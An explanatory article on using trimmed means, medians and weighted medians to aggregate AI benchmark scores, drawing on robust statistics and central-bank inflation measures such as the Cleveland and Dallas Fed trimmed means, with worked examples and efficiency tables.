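# Trimmed Means and Weighted Medians as Headline Benchmark Scores

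## Means, medians and trimmed means

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks that researchers use to test AI systems. Most readers see only the headline score, a single number, usually an average, that people use to report a system's results and compare it with other systems. A current example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each with a weight of 25%.

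A mean score across many unlike tasks can mislead. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 language-model benchmarks and found that an overall score can make a model look broadly competent when it is strong in only a few subdomains. When scores have no upper limit, one task can also dominate the mean. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, report that two game-playing algorithms scored above 50 on one Atari game, on a scale where an average human scores 1.

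Medians and trimmed means limit the effect of a few extreme values on a summary. Edgeworth proposed the weighted median in 1888, and Tukey proposed trimmed and winsorised means for data with outliers in 1962, according to the short history in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025). Price statisticians have used medians and trimmed means since the 1990s to keep a few extreme price changes from moving an inflation rate, and some AI researchers now use them for benchmark scores.

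### From a table of results to one number

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides evaluation into three steps: selecting the items (questions or scenarios), scoring each one, and aggregating the scores. If the evaluator keeps every item, scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, and takes the mean, the result is ordinary accuracy.

Many benchmarks group items into tasks, and a task may be a whole game or software environment with its own summary score. Researchers may also repeat the training or evaluation with fresh randomness, and each repetition is called a run. Agarwal and colleagues arrange the results in a table of M tasks with N runs each. An aggregate is any rule that turns this table into one number.

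Raw scores from different tasks rarely share a unit, so evaluators usually normalise them before combining them. On Atari games, they subtract the random-play score from the system's score, then divide by the difference between the human and random-play scores. Random play then scores 0 and the human scores 1. A system that plays far better than a human can score 12 or 50.

The order of aggregation can change a median, but it does not change a mean as long as every task has the same number of runs. Suppose three tasks have three runs each, with scores of 0, 0 and 0.9 on the first, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0 on the second, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 on the third. The mean of all nine scores is 0.3, and so is the mean of the three task means. But the median of the task means is 0.3, while the median of all nine scores is 0.2. The order can also change a trimmed mean, so "the median score" or "the trimmed score"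 is incomplete without a statement of whether it was computed from individual runs or task means.

### The estimators

Sort n scores from lowest to highest and write them x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ. The mean is their sum divided by n. The median is the middle score, or the point halfway between the two middle scores when n is even.

A trimmed mean drops the k lowest and the k highest scores and averages the rest:

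(xₖ₊₁ + xₖ₊₂ + … + xₙ₋ₖ) / (n − 2k)

The trim fraction α is the share of scores dropped from each end, so k = αn. As Oliveira and colleagues point out, k = 0 gives the ordinary mean and the largest possible k gives a median, so trimmed means range from one to the other. The interquartile mean (IQM) is the trimmed mean with α = 25%, which averages the middle half of the scores.

A winsorised mean replaces each of the k lowest scores with xₖ₊₁ and each of the k highest with xₙ₋ₖ, then averages all n values. An extreme score still counts as low or high, but its distance from the other scores doesn't affect the mean.

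Now take a system with these normalised scores on ten tasks:

0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 12

The ten scores add up to 17.6, so the mean is 1.76. That is well above the human level of 1, although the system beats the human on only one task, matches the human on one and falls short on eight. The median is 0.70. The 10% trimmed mean drops the 0 and the 12, and the remaining eight scores average 5.6 / 8 = 0.70. The 10% winsorised mean replaces the 0 with 0.4 and the 12 with 1.0, and is also 0.70.

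For the IQM, a quarter of ten scores is two and a half. Some software rounds down to two. The alternative is to drop two scores from each end and give the next one in half its weight, and here both methods give 0.70. That all these estimators agree is an accident of the example, because the eight middle scores lie symmetrically around 0.70. They separate as soon as some of the scores change:

| Estimator | Original scores | 0.4 becomes 0 | Four lowest all become 0 | 12 becomes 120 |
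|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.76 | 1.72 | 1.61 | 12.56 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 10% winsorised mean | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| IQM | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

### Adding weights

Benchmarks often give some tasks more weight than others, sometimes without anyone deciding to. If an evaluator averages over all items at once, a task with 500 items counts ten times as much as a task with 50. Consumer price indices have explicit weights, since rent takes more of a household's budget than footwear, so price statisticians had to work out how to trim weight instead of counting values. The same procedure works for benchmark scores:

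1. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and keep each score's weight attached to it.
2. Add up the weights in that order, so that each score occupies a band of the total weight.
3. Cut off the share α of the total weight at each end. Where a cut falls inside a score's band, keep only the part of its weight that lies on the inner side.
4. Multiply each score by the weight it has left, add up the products, and divide by the total weight left.

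Let the weights sum to 1, and let Wᵢ be the cumulative weight up to and including score i. The kept weight of score i is the length of the overlap between the intervals [Wᵢ₋₁, Wᵢ] and [α, 1 − α]. The weighted trimmed mean is the sum of each score times its kept weight, divided by 1 − 2α.

Suppose the task with the score of 0.9 gets 40% of the weight and the other nine tasks share the remaining 60% equally. The 0.9 task then has six fifteenths of the weight, and each other task has one fifteenth. A 10% trim removes 1.5 fifteenths from each end.

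| Score | Weight (fifteenths) | Cumulative weight | Weight kept after a 10% trim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 13 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 14 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 15 | 0 |

The kept weights add up to 12 and the products to 9.4, so the weighted trimmed mean is 0.78. The weighted mean is 1.47. The weighted median is the score at which the cumulative weight reaches half of the total, here 7.5 out of 15. The cumulative weight is 7 after the score of 0.8 and 13 after the score of 0.9, so the weighted median is 0.9, compared with an unweighted median of 0.70.

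Authors differ on two details of this procedure. The first is how to treat a score that straddles a cut. Bryan, Cecchetti and Wiggins (1997), in *Efficient Inflation Estimation*, give a formula that keeps or drops each value whole, depending on whether its cumulative weight falls between the two cuts. Applied literally to the weighted scores above, the formula gives 0.76 instead of 0.78. *The Distribution and Measurement of Inflation* (1998), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, reduces the weight of a straddling component in proportion, as in step 3.

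The 1998 paper defines the weighted median as the price change of whichever component covers the halfway point, but it also describes an alternative that interpolates between neighbouring components. In its example with six components, the two definitions give 0.80 and 0.63. On the bank's real data, which has many small components packed closely around the centre, they differed by an average of only 0.0001 of a percentage point. A benchmark with ten tasks is more like the six-component example. Interpolating between the midpoints of the bands would lower the weighted median calculated above from 0.9 to 0.83.

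The percentage in front of "trimmed mean" can also be ambiguous, because it may refer to the share removed from each end or to the total removed from both. Bryan and Cecchetti (1994), in *Measuring Core Inflation*, average the central 85% of price changes and call the result a 15 percent trimmed mean. *The Distribution and Measurement of Inflation* (1998) also uses the total, so its 50 per cent trimmed mean removes 25% from each end and its 100 per cent trim is the median. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *background on trimmed mean measures of underlying inflation* (2006) instead counts from each end, so the weighted median is the 50 per cent trimmed mean. AI researchers generally count from each end too, and Agarwal and colleagues describe the IQM as the 25% trimmed mean. From here on, percentages refer to the share removed from each end.

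### Influence and breakdown

The influence of a score is how far the aggregate moves when that score changes. In the mean of ten scores, every score has the same influence, because raising any of them by some amount raises the mean by a tenth of that amount. This applies to the 12 as much as to the 0.7, so changing the 12 to 120 raises the mean to 12.56.

The 10% trimmed mean caps this. Whatever number replaces the 12, even minus one million, the trimmed mean stays between 0.575 and 0.70. Bryan and Cecchetti call such statistics "limited-influence estimators". Trimming shifts influence towards the central scores. Each remaining score counts for an eighth of the total instead of a tenth, so the fall from 0.4 to 0 lowers the trimmed mean by 0.05 and the ordinary mean by only 0.04. The median responds to small changes only in the two middle scores.

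This makes the median rather insensitive to progress or decline. Agarwal and colleagues object that zero scores on nearly half of the tasks leave it unchanged. When the four lowest of the ten scores are 0, for example, the median is still 0.70, while the IQM drops to 0.53. This insensitivity also affects what a developer gains by training for the test. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), a model overtakes its rivals under median aggregation only if enough of its dataset scores reach the highest median among those rivals. Improvements that fall short of that median contribute nothing, whereas under the mean every improvement narrows the gap.

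The breakdown point measures resistance to many bad values instead of one. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, define the finite-sample version as the smallest share of the data whose replacement can push the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of ten scores, that share is one in ten, and it shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. For the 10% trimmed mean, it is two in ten. If the 1.0 and the 12 both become 1,000, the trim removes only one of them and the result jumps to about 126. The IQM breaks down at three in ten and the median at five in ten. No estimator that shifts along with the data can do better than about half.

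In large samples, the breakdown point of a trimmed mean is its trim fraction. Dhar and Chaudhuri cite a matching result of Huber's for normal data with one-sided contamination. The worst-case bias of the trimmed mean is finite, though not necessarily small, as long as the contaminated share does not exceed the trim fraction, and becomes infinite once it does.

Weights can undo much of this protection. When the 0.9 task has 40% of the weight, a 10% trim cannot remove it, and that one score can move the weighted trimmed mean arbitrarily far. The weighted median is more robust, but it now breaks down after three tasks are corrupted instead of five, if the heavy task is one of them. Even without a breakdown, it equals the heavy task's score whenever that score is between 0.4 and 1.0. Anyone who reports a weighted median over a few categories should check that it is not just the score of the most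 heavily weighted one.

The formal definition of breakdown also assumes that estimates can go to infinity. Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so one corrupted item in a thousand moves an average accuracy by at most 0.001. Breakdown matters most for scores without a ceiling, such as human-normalised game scores.

### Estimator and estimand

Whether 0.70 is a better answer than 1.76 depends on what someone wants to know. Statisticians call that quantity the estimand. The rule for estimating it from data is the estimator, and a trimmed mean is one example. Agarwal and colleagues apply this distinction to runs. Their "sample median" comes from the few runs that researchers carry out, and their "true median" is what researchers would get with unlimited runs. More runs bring the sample median closer to the true median, but not to the true mean, which is a different estimand.

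Small choices in a scoring pipeline can change the estimand without anyone noticing. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can organise scattered information into hierarchies, computes a Structure Score for each task and then averages the scores. Multiplying the averaged components instead "would change the estimand", as its documentation warns, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

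One way to read a trimmed mean is as a less noisy estimate of the ordinary mean. Oliveira and colleagues take this view. Assuming independent draws from one distribution with finite variance, they prove that the trimmed mean's error has the kind of bound that normally distributed data would give, even when the data have much heavier tails. In their most general theorem, the number of values to drop depends on the confidence wanted and not on the sample size. For 95% confidence it is five from each end, which is 5% of a sample of 100 but 0.05% of a sample of 10,000. The theorem therefore does not support using an IQM to estimate the mean, because an IQM drops a quarter of the values from each end whatever the sample size.

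On the other reading, the trimmed mean is a quantity in its own right. In *Descriptive Statistics for Nonparametric Models II. Location*, Bickel and Lehmann (1975) define measures of location without assuming that the distribution is symmetric, and they include the trimmed mean of a whole population among these measures. Their reason for preferring it is that, of the three classes of measures they considered, only trimmed means and certain other weighted quantiles were both robust and sure to have estimators with high efficiency (low variance) relative to the mean.

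For a symmetric distribution, the mean, the median and every trimmed mean are equal, so it doesn't matter whether a trimmed mean is read as an estimate of the mean or as a description of the middle tasks. The distinction matters a lot for the ten scores. Suppose they represent a large pool in which one task in ten yields a 12. The pool's mean is then 1.76, but a 10% trimmed mean converges to 0.70 as researchers add tasks. That is a badly wrong estimate of the mean, though it exactly describes how the system does on the middle 80% of tasks. If the 12 instead came from a bug in the scoring code, 0.70 is also a much better estimate of the mean than 1.76.

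Evaluators can sometimes use an outside standard to choose the aggregate. *FLARE* (2026), a method for evaluating models that turn text into numerical vectors, compared the mean, the median and the 10% trimmed mean as ways to combine many pairwise scores into one score per model. The median had the highest average Pearson correlation, at 0.56, against 0.54 for the mean and 0.53 for the trimmed mean. The gaps were much larger on individual datasets. On two sentence-similarity datasets, the median reached a correlation of 0.83 while the mean got no higher than 0.45, because a few pairs with anomalous scores distorted the mean. The mean won by 0.62 to 0.43 on one smaller dataset, and the trimmed mean did best on a retrieval dataset, at 0.84. *FLARE* adopted the median as its default.

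## When trimming gives a more precise estimate

When data are symmetric, the mean, the median and every trimmed mean converge on the same number and differ only in how much data they need to get close to it. Statisticians compare them by variance. An estimator with half the variance of another on the same data is twice as efficient, so the other needs twice as many observations to match its precision.

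### Why the tails matter

The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, and the median minimises the sum of absolute distances. Under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the density at distance d from the centre is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²). The centre that makes a sample most probable is therefore the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is the mean, and no unbiased estimator has a lower variance. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Its density is proportional to exp(−|d|/b) for some scale b, so the centre that makes a sample most probable is the one with the smallest sum of absolute distances, which is the median.

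Extreme values are so rare in normal data that when one occurs, it is evidence about where the centre lies. Heavy-tailed data produce them more often, wherever the centre is, so they mostly add noise to the mean.

Suppose n independent observations have variance σ², density f and median m. In large samples, the variances of the three estimators are approximately:

- mean: σ² / n
- median: 1 / (4n f(m)²)
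- trimmed mean: V(α) / n

Let a and b be the points that cut off the lowest and highest share α of the distribution, and let M be the mean of what lies between them. Jurečková, Koenker and Welsh (1994), in *Adaptive Choice of Trimming Proportions*, give V(α) as:

V(α) = [∫ₐᵇ (x − M)² f(x) dx + α(a − M)² + α(b − M)²] / (1 − 2α)²

The integral covers the values that remain after trimming. The other two terms count each dropped value as if it lay at the nearest cut point, so dropped values still add to the variance. An ordinary standard error computed from only the remaining values omits this contribution. With a 10% trim on normal data, that standard error is about 28% too small.

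The formulas give these efficiencies relative to the mean, where a higher number is better:

| Estimator | Normal | Normal with 10% contamination | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% trimmed mean | 0.97 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 0.94 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| IQM | 0.84 | 1.29 | 1.63 |
| Median | 0.64 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The contaminated data follow an example that Tukey published in 1960 and that Kafadar (2003) describes in detail in *John Tukey and Robustness*. Most observations come from a standard normal distribution, and a small share come from a second normal distribution with the same centre and three times the standard deviation. The main argument for light trimming is that a 5% trimmed mean is 37% more efficient than the mean when that share is 10%, and only 3% less efficient on clean normal data. The median is a worse choice here because it is 36% less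 efficient than the mean on clean data and only matches it at 10% contamination.

*Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973) compares the same estimators with the best possible one. The mean's efficiency falls to about 70% at 10% contamination, while that of a 6% trimmed mean stays above about 95% at every contamination level from zero to 10%. Tukey recommended the trimmed mean as a "frequently useful compromise". According to Kafadar, he also saw little point in reading efficiency figures more precisely than ±10%, so the difference between 1.37 and 1.39 in the table is not a reason to prefer a 10% trim.

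Trimming can also reduce precision only so far when the distribution is symmetric. Moving the tails in to the cut points can only shrink their squared distances from the centre, so the bracket in the formula for V(α) never exceeds σ². The efficiency of a trimmed mean relative to the mean is therefore at least (1 − 2α)², which is 0.81 for a 5% trim and 0.64 for a 10% trim, but only 0.25 for the IQM. The median has no such lower bound, because if the data form two clusters with almost nothing between them, f(m) is close to zero and the median's variance becomes very large.

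Distributions with heavier tails need more trimming. On Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails than the normal, the mean reaches 50% of the best possible efficiency. Jurečková and colleagues calculate that a slightly smoothed trimmed mean reaches about 85% with a 5% trim and 99% with a 20% trim. They note that V(α) is typically almost constant over most of its range, so a somewhat wrong trim fraction usually reduces precision only slightly.

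All these figures are for equal weights. If the ten tasks in the earlier example were equally noisy, giving one of them 40% of the weight would double the variance of the mean. Kafadar reports a bound of Tukey's that the variance of any weighted mean rises by at most 12.5% if the ratio of actual to ideal weight varies by a factor of two across observations, and by at most 56% if it varies by a factor of four.

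### Physical measurements

Hampel collected reports of gross errors, such as misplaced decimal points and copying mistakes, and concluded that 5–10% wrong values "seem to be the rule rather than the exception". Even careful measurements have somewhat heavy tails. He cites an analysis of nine long series of observations whose errors resembled t distributions with five to nine degrees of freedom. For such distributions, the mean is 80% to 93% efficient.

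Stigler (1977), in *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, tested eleven estimators on measurements of quantities that physicists have since measured precisely. His twenty data sets included determinations of the sun's parallax from 1761, the earth's density from 1798 and the speed of light from around 1880. He compared each estimate with the modern value. Light trimming improved somewhat on the mean, but the mean did better than many of the more elaborate estimators that statisticians had recently proposed.

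According to Oliveira and colleagues, the 10% trimmed mean was often among the very best in Stigler's comparison. They add that a 1982 analysis by Rocke and colleagues did not quite confirm his result, though the trimmed mean still performed well. One reason to expect modest gains in such a test is that old instruments had systematic errors, and trimming can't correct an error that makes every reading too high.

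### Consumer and producer prices

Monthly price changes have much heavier tails than most physical measurements. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland publishes two robust estimates of inflation in the US consumer price index (CPI). Its *Median CPI* is the weighted median of the components' inflation rates, with expenditure shares as weights. Its 16% trimmed-mean CPI drops 8% of the weight from each end of the distribution of those rates.

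Four of the bank's 45 components are regional versions of owners' equivalent rent, an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. Owners' equivalent rent has a very large weight, so splitting it makes it less likely that one component determines the median by itself.

Bryan and colleagues tested how much trimming helps. Nobody observes the true trend of inflation, so they used a stand-in, the average of actual inflation over the 36 months centred on the month in question. They then computed the trimmed mean for each month from 1967 to 1997, at every trim from zero to the median, and measured how far each version typically lay from the stand-in. These are the root-mean-square errors, in percentage points at annual rates:

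| Monthly estimate | Consumer prices | Producer prices |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all components | 2.50 | 6.91 |
| Mean without food and energy | 2.31 | 4.14 |
| Weighted median | 2.04 | 3.98 |
| Best trimmed mean | 1.93 (9% trim) | 3.80 (40% trim) |

Compared with the mean, the best trim cut the error by nearly 23% for consumer prices and by 45% for producer prices. It was therefore about 1.7 and 3.3 times as efficient, respectively, in terms of squared error.

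Bryan and colleagues chose these trims on the same data they used to measure the gains, which slightly overstates the gains. But the exact choice made little difference. For consumer prices, every trim from 5% to 48% gave an error within 5% of the lowest. In simulations of producer prices from successive ten-year periods, the 40% trim's error was within 5% of the lowest in 33 of 36 periods.

The best trim depended on how finely the data were divided. With 142 to 175 consumer price components instead of 36, the median kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) rose from 9.7 to 43. The best trim rose to 16%, and it cut the error nearly in half. Averaging each component over three months before trimming lowered the best trim from 9% to 6%. In a benchmark, individual items, whole tasks and averages over several runs may also have different tails, so an evaluator has no particular reason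 to expect a trim fraction chosen for one level to suit another.

More recent data show the same pattern. In *Reading Inflation Through the Trimmed Mean* (August 2026), the economist Rupert rebuilt the Cleveland Fed's measures over 172 months. He also simulated data with increasingly heavy tails and found that the trimmed mean becomes more precise than the mean once excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, which is zero for a normal distribution) passes about 0.5. With still heavier tails, the median is the most precise of the three. CPI components have an excess kurtosis of around 6 in a typical month, and Rupert found that for these data the trimmed mean was about 2.2 times as efficient as the mean, and the median about 6 times as efficient as the mean.

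However, kurtosis alone does not settle the choice, because the median benefits from a dense cluster of values at the centre. Tukey's contaminated normal has an excess kurtosis of 5.3 at 10% contamination, yet the median is no better than the mean. The Laplace distribution has an excess kurtosis of only 3, but the median is twice as efficient as the mean. Rupert describes CPI data as a tight cluster of prices plus a lone outlier such as gasoline.

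In March 2026, gasoline prices jumped by more than 21% and headline CPI inflation reached an annual rate of 12.6%, while the trimmed mean was 2.4% and the median 2.8%. In June, energy prices fell back and the headline rate dropped to −4.0%, while the trimmed mean was 0.6%. Over Rupert's full sample, the standard deviation of the monthly rate was 3.4 for the headline, 1.8 for the trimmed mean and 1.6 for the median.

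A steadier series isn't necessarily closer to the trend. The median was the steadiest in Rupert's sample, but in the 1967–1997 data it had a slightly larger error than the 9% trimmed mean. Rupert considers the trimmed mean the better all-round estimate because it keeps more of the distribution and follows the headline's underlying trend more closely.

Another way to reduce noise is to wait for more months of data. *How Should the Fed Measure Inflation?* (Money and Banking, August 2026), by Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz, compares trimming with waiting. It uses the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Federal Reserve targets, and the Dallas Fed's trimmed mean, which drops more from the top than from the bottom. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz averaged each measure over the latest 3, 6, 12 or 18 months and compared the result with a 36-month centred average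 of headline inflation for 1995–2024.

With three months of data, the typical error was more than 1.5 percentage points for headline inflation, 0.76 for inflation without food and energy, and 0.63 for the trimmed mean. With six months, the last two were about equally accurate. Headline inflation tracked the trend well only with roughly 18 months of data, and by then its average shared much of its data with the 36-month benchmark. Longer windows made the trimmed mean less accurate because trimming had already removed most of the noise, so adding older months mainly made the estimate out of date.

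None of this identifies a single correct trim. In *Extending the Range of Robust PCE Inflation Measures*, Ocampo, Schoenle and Smith (2023) tested a wide set of trims on PCE data, mainly for 1970–2022, including trims that dropped different shares from the top and bottom. The best trims varied across periods and were larger when the target was future inflation. Many trims had average errors statistically indistinguishable from the lowest, but their estimates of trend inflation in any given month differed by 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

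That is a large disagreement when the inflation target is 2%. It is easy to miss because the error curve is flat, meaning the choice of trim barely affects the average error. But that choice can still change a single month's reading, just as it could change which of two AI systems scores higher on one benchmark. Ocampo and colleagues recommend reporting the range across near-optimal trims.

### Do benchmark tasks meet the conditions?

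The gains for prices depend on heavy tails, near symmetry and a shared trend that all the components help to estimate. Benchmarks differ a lot in how well they meet these conditions.

Scores without a ceiling, such as human-normalised game scores, could plausibly have heavy tails. The ten scores from the earlier example have an excess kurtosis of 5.0, not far below the CPI's. But the excess kurtosis of ten scores can't exceed about 5.1, however extreme the outlier, so it is a poor measure of tail weight for small benchmarks.

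Trimming can make the estimate less precise when the scores are accuracies, which can't go below 0 or above 1. If a system's task accuracies are spread evenly across that range, the variance formula gives a trimmed mean an efficiency of 1 / (1 + 4α) relative to the mean. That is 0.71 for a 10% trim, 0.50 for the IQM and 0.33 for the median, so an evaluator who switched from the mean to the IQM would need twice as many tasks for the same precision. The median does even worse if the system solves some tasks almost always and others almost never. Bounded scores can still have heavy tails, for instance when nearly all tasks score between 0.85 and 0.95 and a few score close to 0, but then they are also strongly skewed.

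Gaps between scores can also make an ordinary confidence interval around the IQM badly wrong. Stigler (1973), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the Trimmed Mean*, proved that the trimmed mean is approximately normal in large samples only if the percentiles at which it cuts are uniquely defined. If exactly a quarter of a large pool of tasks score 0 and the rest score at least 0.3, the 25th percentile is not uniquely defined, because any number between 0 and 0.3 qualifies.

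The symmetry assumption often fails too. A few very high game scores skew a distribution to the right, and accuracies near the ceiling skew to the left. In these cases, a lower variance is not evidence that the trimmed mean is closer to the true mean.

The shared trend is the hardest condition to carry over to benchmarks. Economists can treat a jump in gasoline prices as noise because they want the slow-moving trend behind all prices, and because most price shocks are specific to one market. Rupert found that even at its 2023 peak, the strongest common factor explained less than a quarter of the variation across components. In a benchmark, a task can be an outlier because it is hard for the system, and it will probably be just as hard in the next run. If the headline score is supposed to cover that task, the task's low score is part of what the headline should measure.

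Hampel writes that robust methods do not apply in this kind of case, where the members of a population really do differ and the goal is their expected value. He gives incomes as an example and advises paying special attention to the tails. The case for trimming across tasks is weaker still if the goal is to summarise only the benchmark's own tasks. The mean over all of them has no sampling error from the choice of tasks, so there is none for trimming to reduce. Only the randomness between runs remains. Repeated runs of one system on one task are closer to repeated measurements of the speed of light, although a failed training run may reflect a real property of the training method.

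Trimmed inflation measures exclude extreme price changes rather than high prices, so cars aren't dropped for costing more than bread. The closest counterpart in AI evaluation is the difference between two systems' scores on the same task, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty. If a new system scores 0.05 points higher than the old one on nine games and 6 points lower on the tenth, the mean difference is −0.555 and the 10% trimmed mean of the differences is 0.05. To choose between these estimates, an evaluator would have to rerun the tenth game to see whether the drop recurs.

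## When trimming gives a biased estimate

A trimmed mean is a good estimate of the ordinary mean only if the values it drops at the two ends balance each other. In a skewed distribution one tail is longer, so the dropped values don't balance, and trimming moves the estimate away from the long tail.

### How skew moves the estimate

Suppose a system has these accuracies, in percent, on ten easy tasks:

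15, 50, 66, 75, 83, 90, 92, 95, 96, 98

It does well on most of them and badly on a few, so the long tail is on the left. The mean is 76. On ten hard tasks, the same system has the mirror image of these accuracies:

2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 17, 25, 34, 50, 85

Here the long tail is on the right, and the mean is 24. Trimming has these effects:

| Trim | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (mean) | 76.0 | 24.0 |
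| 10% from each end | 80.9 | 19.1 |
| 20% from each end | 83.5 | 16.5 |
| 30% from each end | 85.0 | 15.0 |
| 40% from each end (median) | 86.5 | 13.5 |
| 10% from the bottom, 30% from the top | 76.0 | 11.5 |

Trimming equally from both ends makes the easy tasks look easier and the hard tasks look harder, and the gap grows with the trim fraction. The size of the gap follows from simple arithmetic. Let d be the total share of values dropped, D their average, and K the average of the values kept. The mean is then (1 − d)K + dD, so

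K − mean = d × (K − D)

The 20% trim on the easy tasks drops 15, 50, 96 and 98, which average 64.75. The kept scores average 83.5, so the trimmed mean is 0.4 × (83.5 − 64.75) = 7.5 points above the mean. A trimmed mean equals the mean exactly when the dropped and kept values have the same average. This is always true of a symmetric distribution, and it can be true of a skewed one with the right cut-offs.

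If the ten easy tasks represent a large pool, accuracies in the pool have a standard deviation of about 25 points. The standard error of the mean is about 4.6 points with 30 tasks and 2.5 points with 100. The 20% trimmed mean has a bias of about 7.5 points at both sizes, so it is a worse estimate of the pool's mean than the ordinary mean is.

The trim in the last row of the table removes the bias on the easy tasks, whose scores skew left, by cutting more from the top. The dropped scores of 15, 95, 96 and 98 average 76, the same as the scores that remain. But the scores on the hard tasks skew right, so the same rule makes the bias worse. It gives 11.5 when the mean is 24, an error of 12.5 points, compared with 7.5 points for the symmetric trim that drops the same number of tasks.

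### The Dallas Fed's asymmetric trim

The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas corrects for left skew in this way when it computes its trimmed-mean PCE inflation rate. Each month it sorts the price changes of 177 spending categories, drops the lowest 24% and the highest 31% by weight, and averages the remaining 45%. In February 2026, the categories it dropped included telephone equipment (down at an annual rate of 50.8%) and moving, storage and freight services (up at an annual rate of 384.6%), according to Brookings' *What are trimmed mean and median inflation rates?* (2026).

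The left skew comes mainly from goods. For decades, goods prices rose more slowly than services prices, and many fell, so the largest price declines lay further from the middle than the largest increases. Atkinson, Dolmas and Zarutskie (2026), in *Skewness warrants caution as Trimmed Mean PCE inflation eases*, explain that a symmetric trim would therefore have exceeded headline inflation on average. The bank chose its cut-offs so that the trimmed mean best matched three measures of the medium-term trend in headline inflation from 1977 to 2009.

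This worked well for a long time. Brookings reports that from 2005 to 2018 the first published readings of the trimmed mean averaged 1.78%, compared with 1.77% for headline inflation and 1.61% for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy. The bank set the cut-offs using data that included the first few of those years, so this is only partly an independent test. The weighted median of PCE price changes has no such correction, and since 2000 it has averaged about 0.3 percentage points more than the Dallas trimmed mean.

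### The late signal in 2021

During the pandemic, goods prices surged as consumers bought more goods and supply chains broke down. Some services also became much more expensive as demand recovered from the lockdowns. The long tail moved to the right, and the Dallas Fed's rule now cut more from the side with the unusual price changes.

Atkinson, Dolmas and Zarutskie report in *Alternative Trimmed Mean PCE inflation measure better tracked price surge* (2026) that headline and core inflation both passed 3% in April 2021, while the trimmed mean did not until November. Employ America, a research and advocacy group, compared the asymmetric Dallas rule with a symmetric trim like the one the Cleveland Fed uses for consumer prices. It found a stark difference in timing and size, and concluded that the asymmetric trim suited the decades of falling goods prices but had been less robust since.

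Cecchetti and Schoenholtz argue in Money and Banking that this had a systematic cause. The skew and the bias are both small in calm periods, but a broad surge in prices lengthens the right tail, so the event that raises the trend also pushes the trimmed mean below it. They connect the low readings in 2021 with the Federal Reserve's slow response. But those readings can't fully explain the delay, because policymakers could also see headline and core inflation above 3% from April and still did not raise interest rates until 2022.

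The Cleveland Fed's *Adjusting Median and Trimmed-Mean Inflation Rates for Bias Based on Skewness* (2022) estimated the size of the bias. Its researchers took these steps:

1. For each month, subtract headline PCE inflation from the median or trimmed-mean rate.
2. Average these gaps over 36 months centred on the month in question, leaving out the single highest and lowest gap. This average is the estimated bias.
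3. Measure the skew of each month's price changes with two coefficients that extreme values barely affect, and average the result over the past 12 months.
4. Regress the bias on the skew, and use the fitted line to correct current readings.

One of the coefficients in step 3, Bowley's, compares how far the two quartiles lie from the median:

(upper quartile + lower quartile − 2 × median) / (upper quartile − lower quartile)

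It runs from −1 to 1 and is −0.41 for the easy tasks above and 0.41 for the hard ones. Kelly's coefficient uses the same formula with the 10th and 90th percentiles.

Skew explained about 40% to 50% of the variation in the bias between 1986 and 2020. For December 2021, the correction raised the trimmed mean from 3.05% to 3.39% and the median from 3.61% to 3.75%. The two measures also behaved much more alike after the correction, as expected if skew was a main reason they differed. A companion analysis of the CPI found a much larger bias of 0.95 to 1.15 percentage points.

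These figures are less certain than they look. The regression used bias estimates only up to May 2020, and price changes had been skewed to the left for most of that time, so applying the fitted line to the pandemic meant extrapolating into a range with few earlier observations. Separate evidence does support measuring skew, however. *Improving Inflation Forecasts Using Robust Measures* (Verbrugge and Zaman, 2022) found that trimmed means improve forecasts of PCE inflation mostly by providing information about the trend, and that adding a skew measure improves the forecasts further.

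### The Dallas Fed's warning of April 2026

The skew shifted again after the United States raised tariffs in 2025. Over the 12 months to February 2026, core inflation was 3.0%, but the Dallas trimmed mean was only 2.3%. Atkinson and colleagues tested which of the two gives a better indication of where headline inflation is going. For each horizon h from one to 24 months, they estimated a regression of this form:

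headline(t + h) − headline(t) = a + b × [core(t) − headline(t)] + c × [trimmed(t) − headline(t)] + lagged changes

All the rates cover 12 months. If c is 1 and b is 0, headline inflation eventually closes its whole gap to the trimmed mean, and core inflation adds nothing to the forecast. Their results were generally close to this. The coefficient on the trimmed mean rose with the horizon and was near 1 after 12 months, while the coefficient on core stayed near zero.

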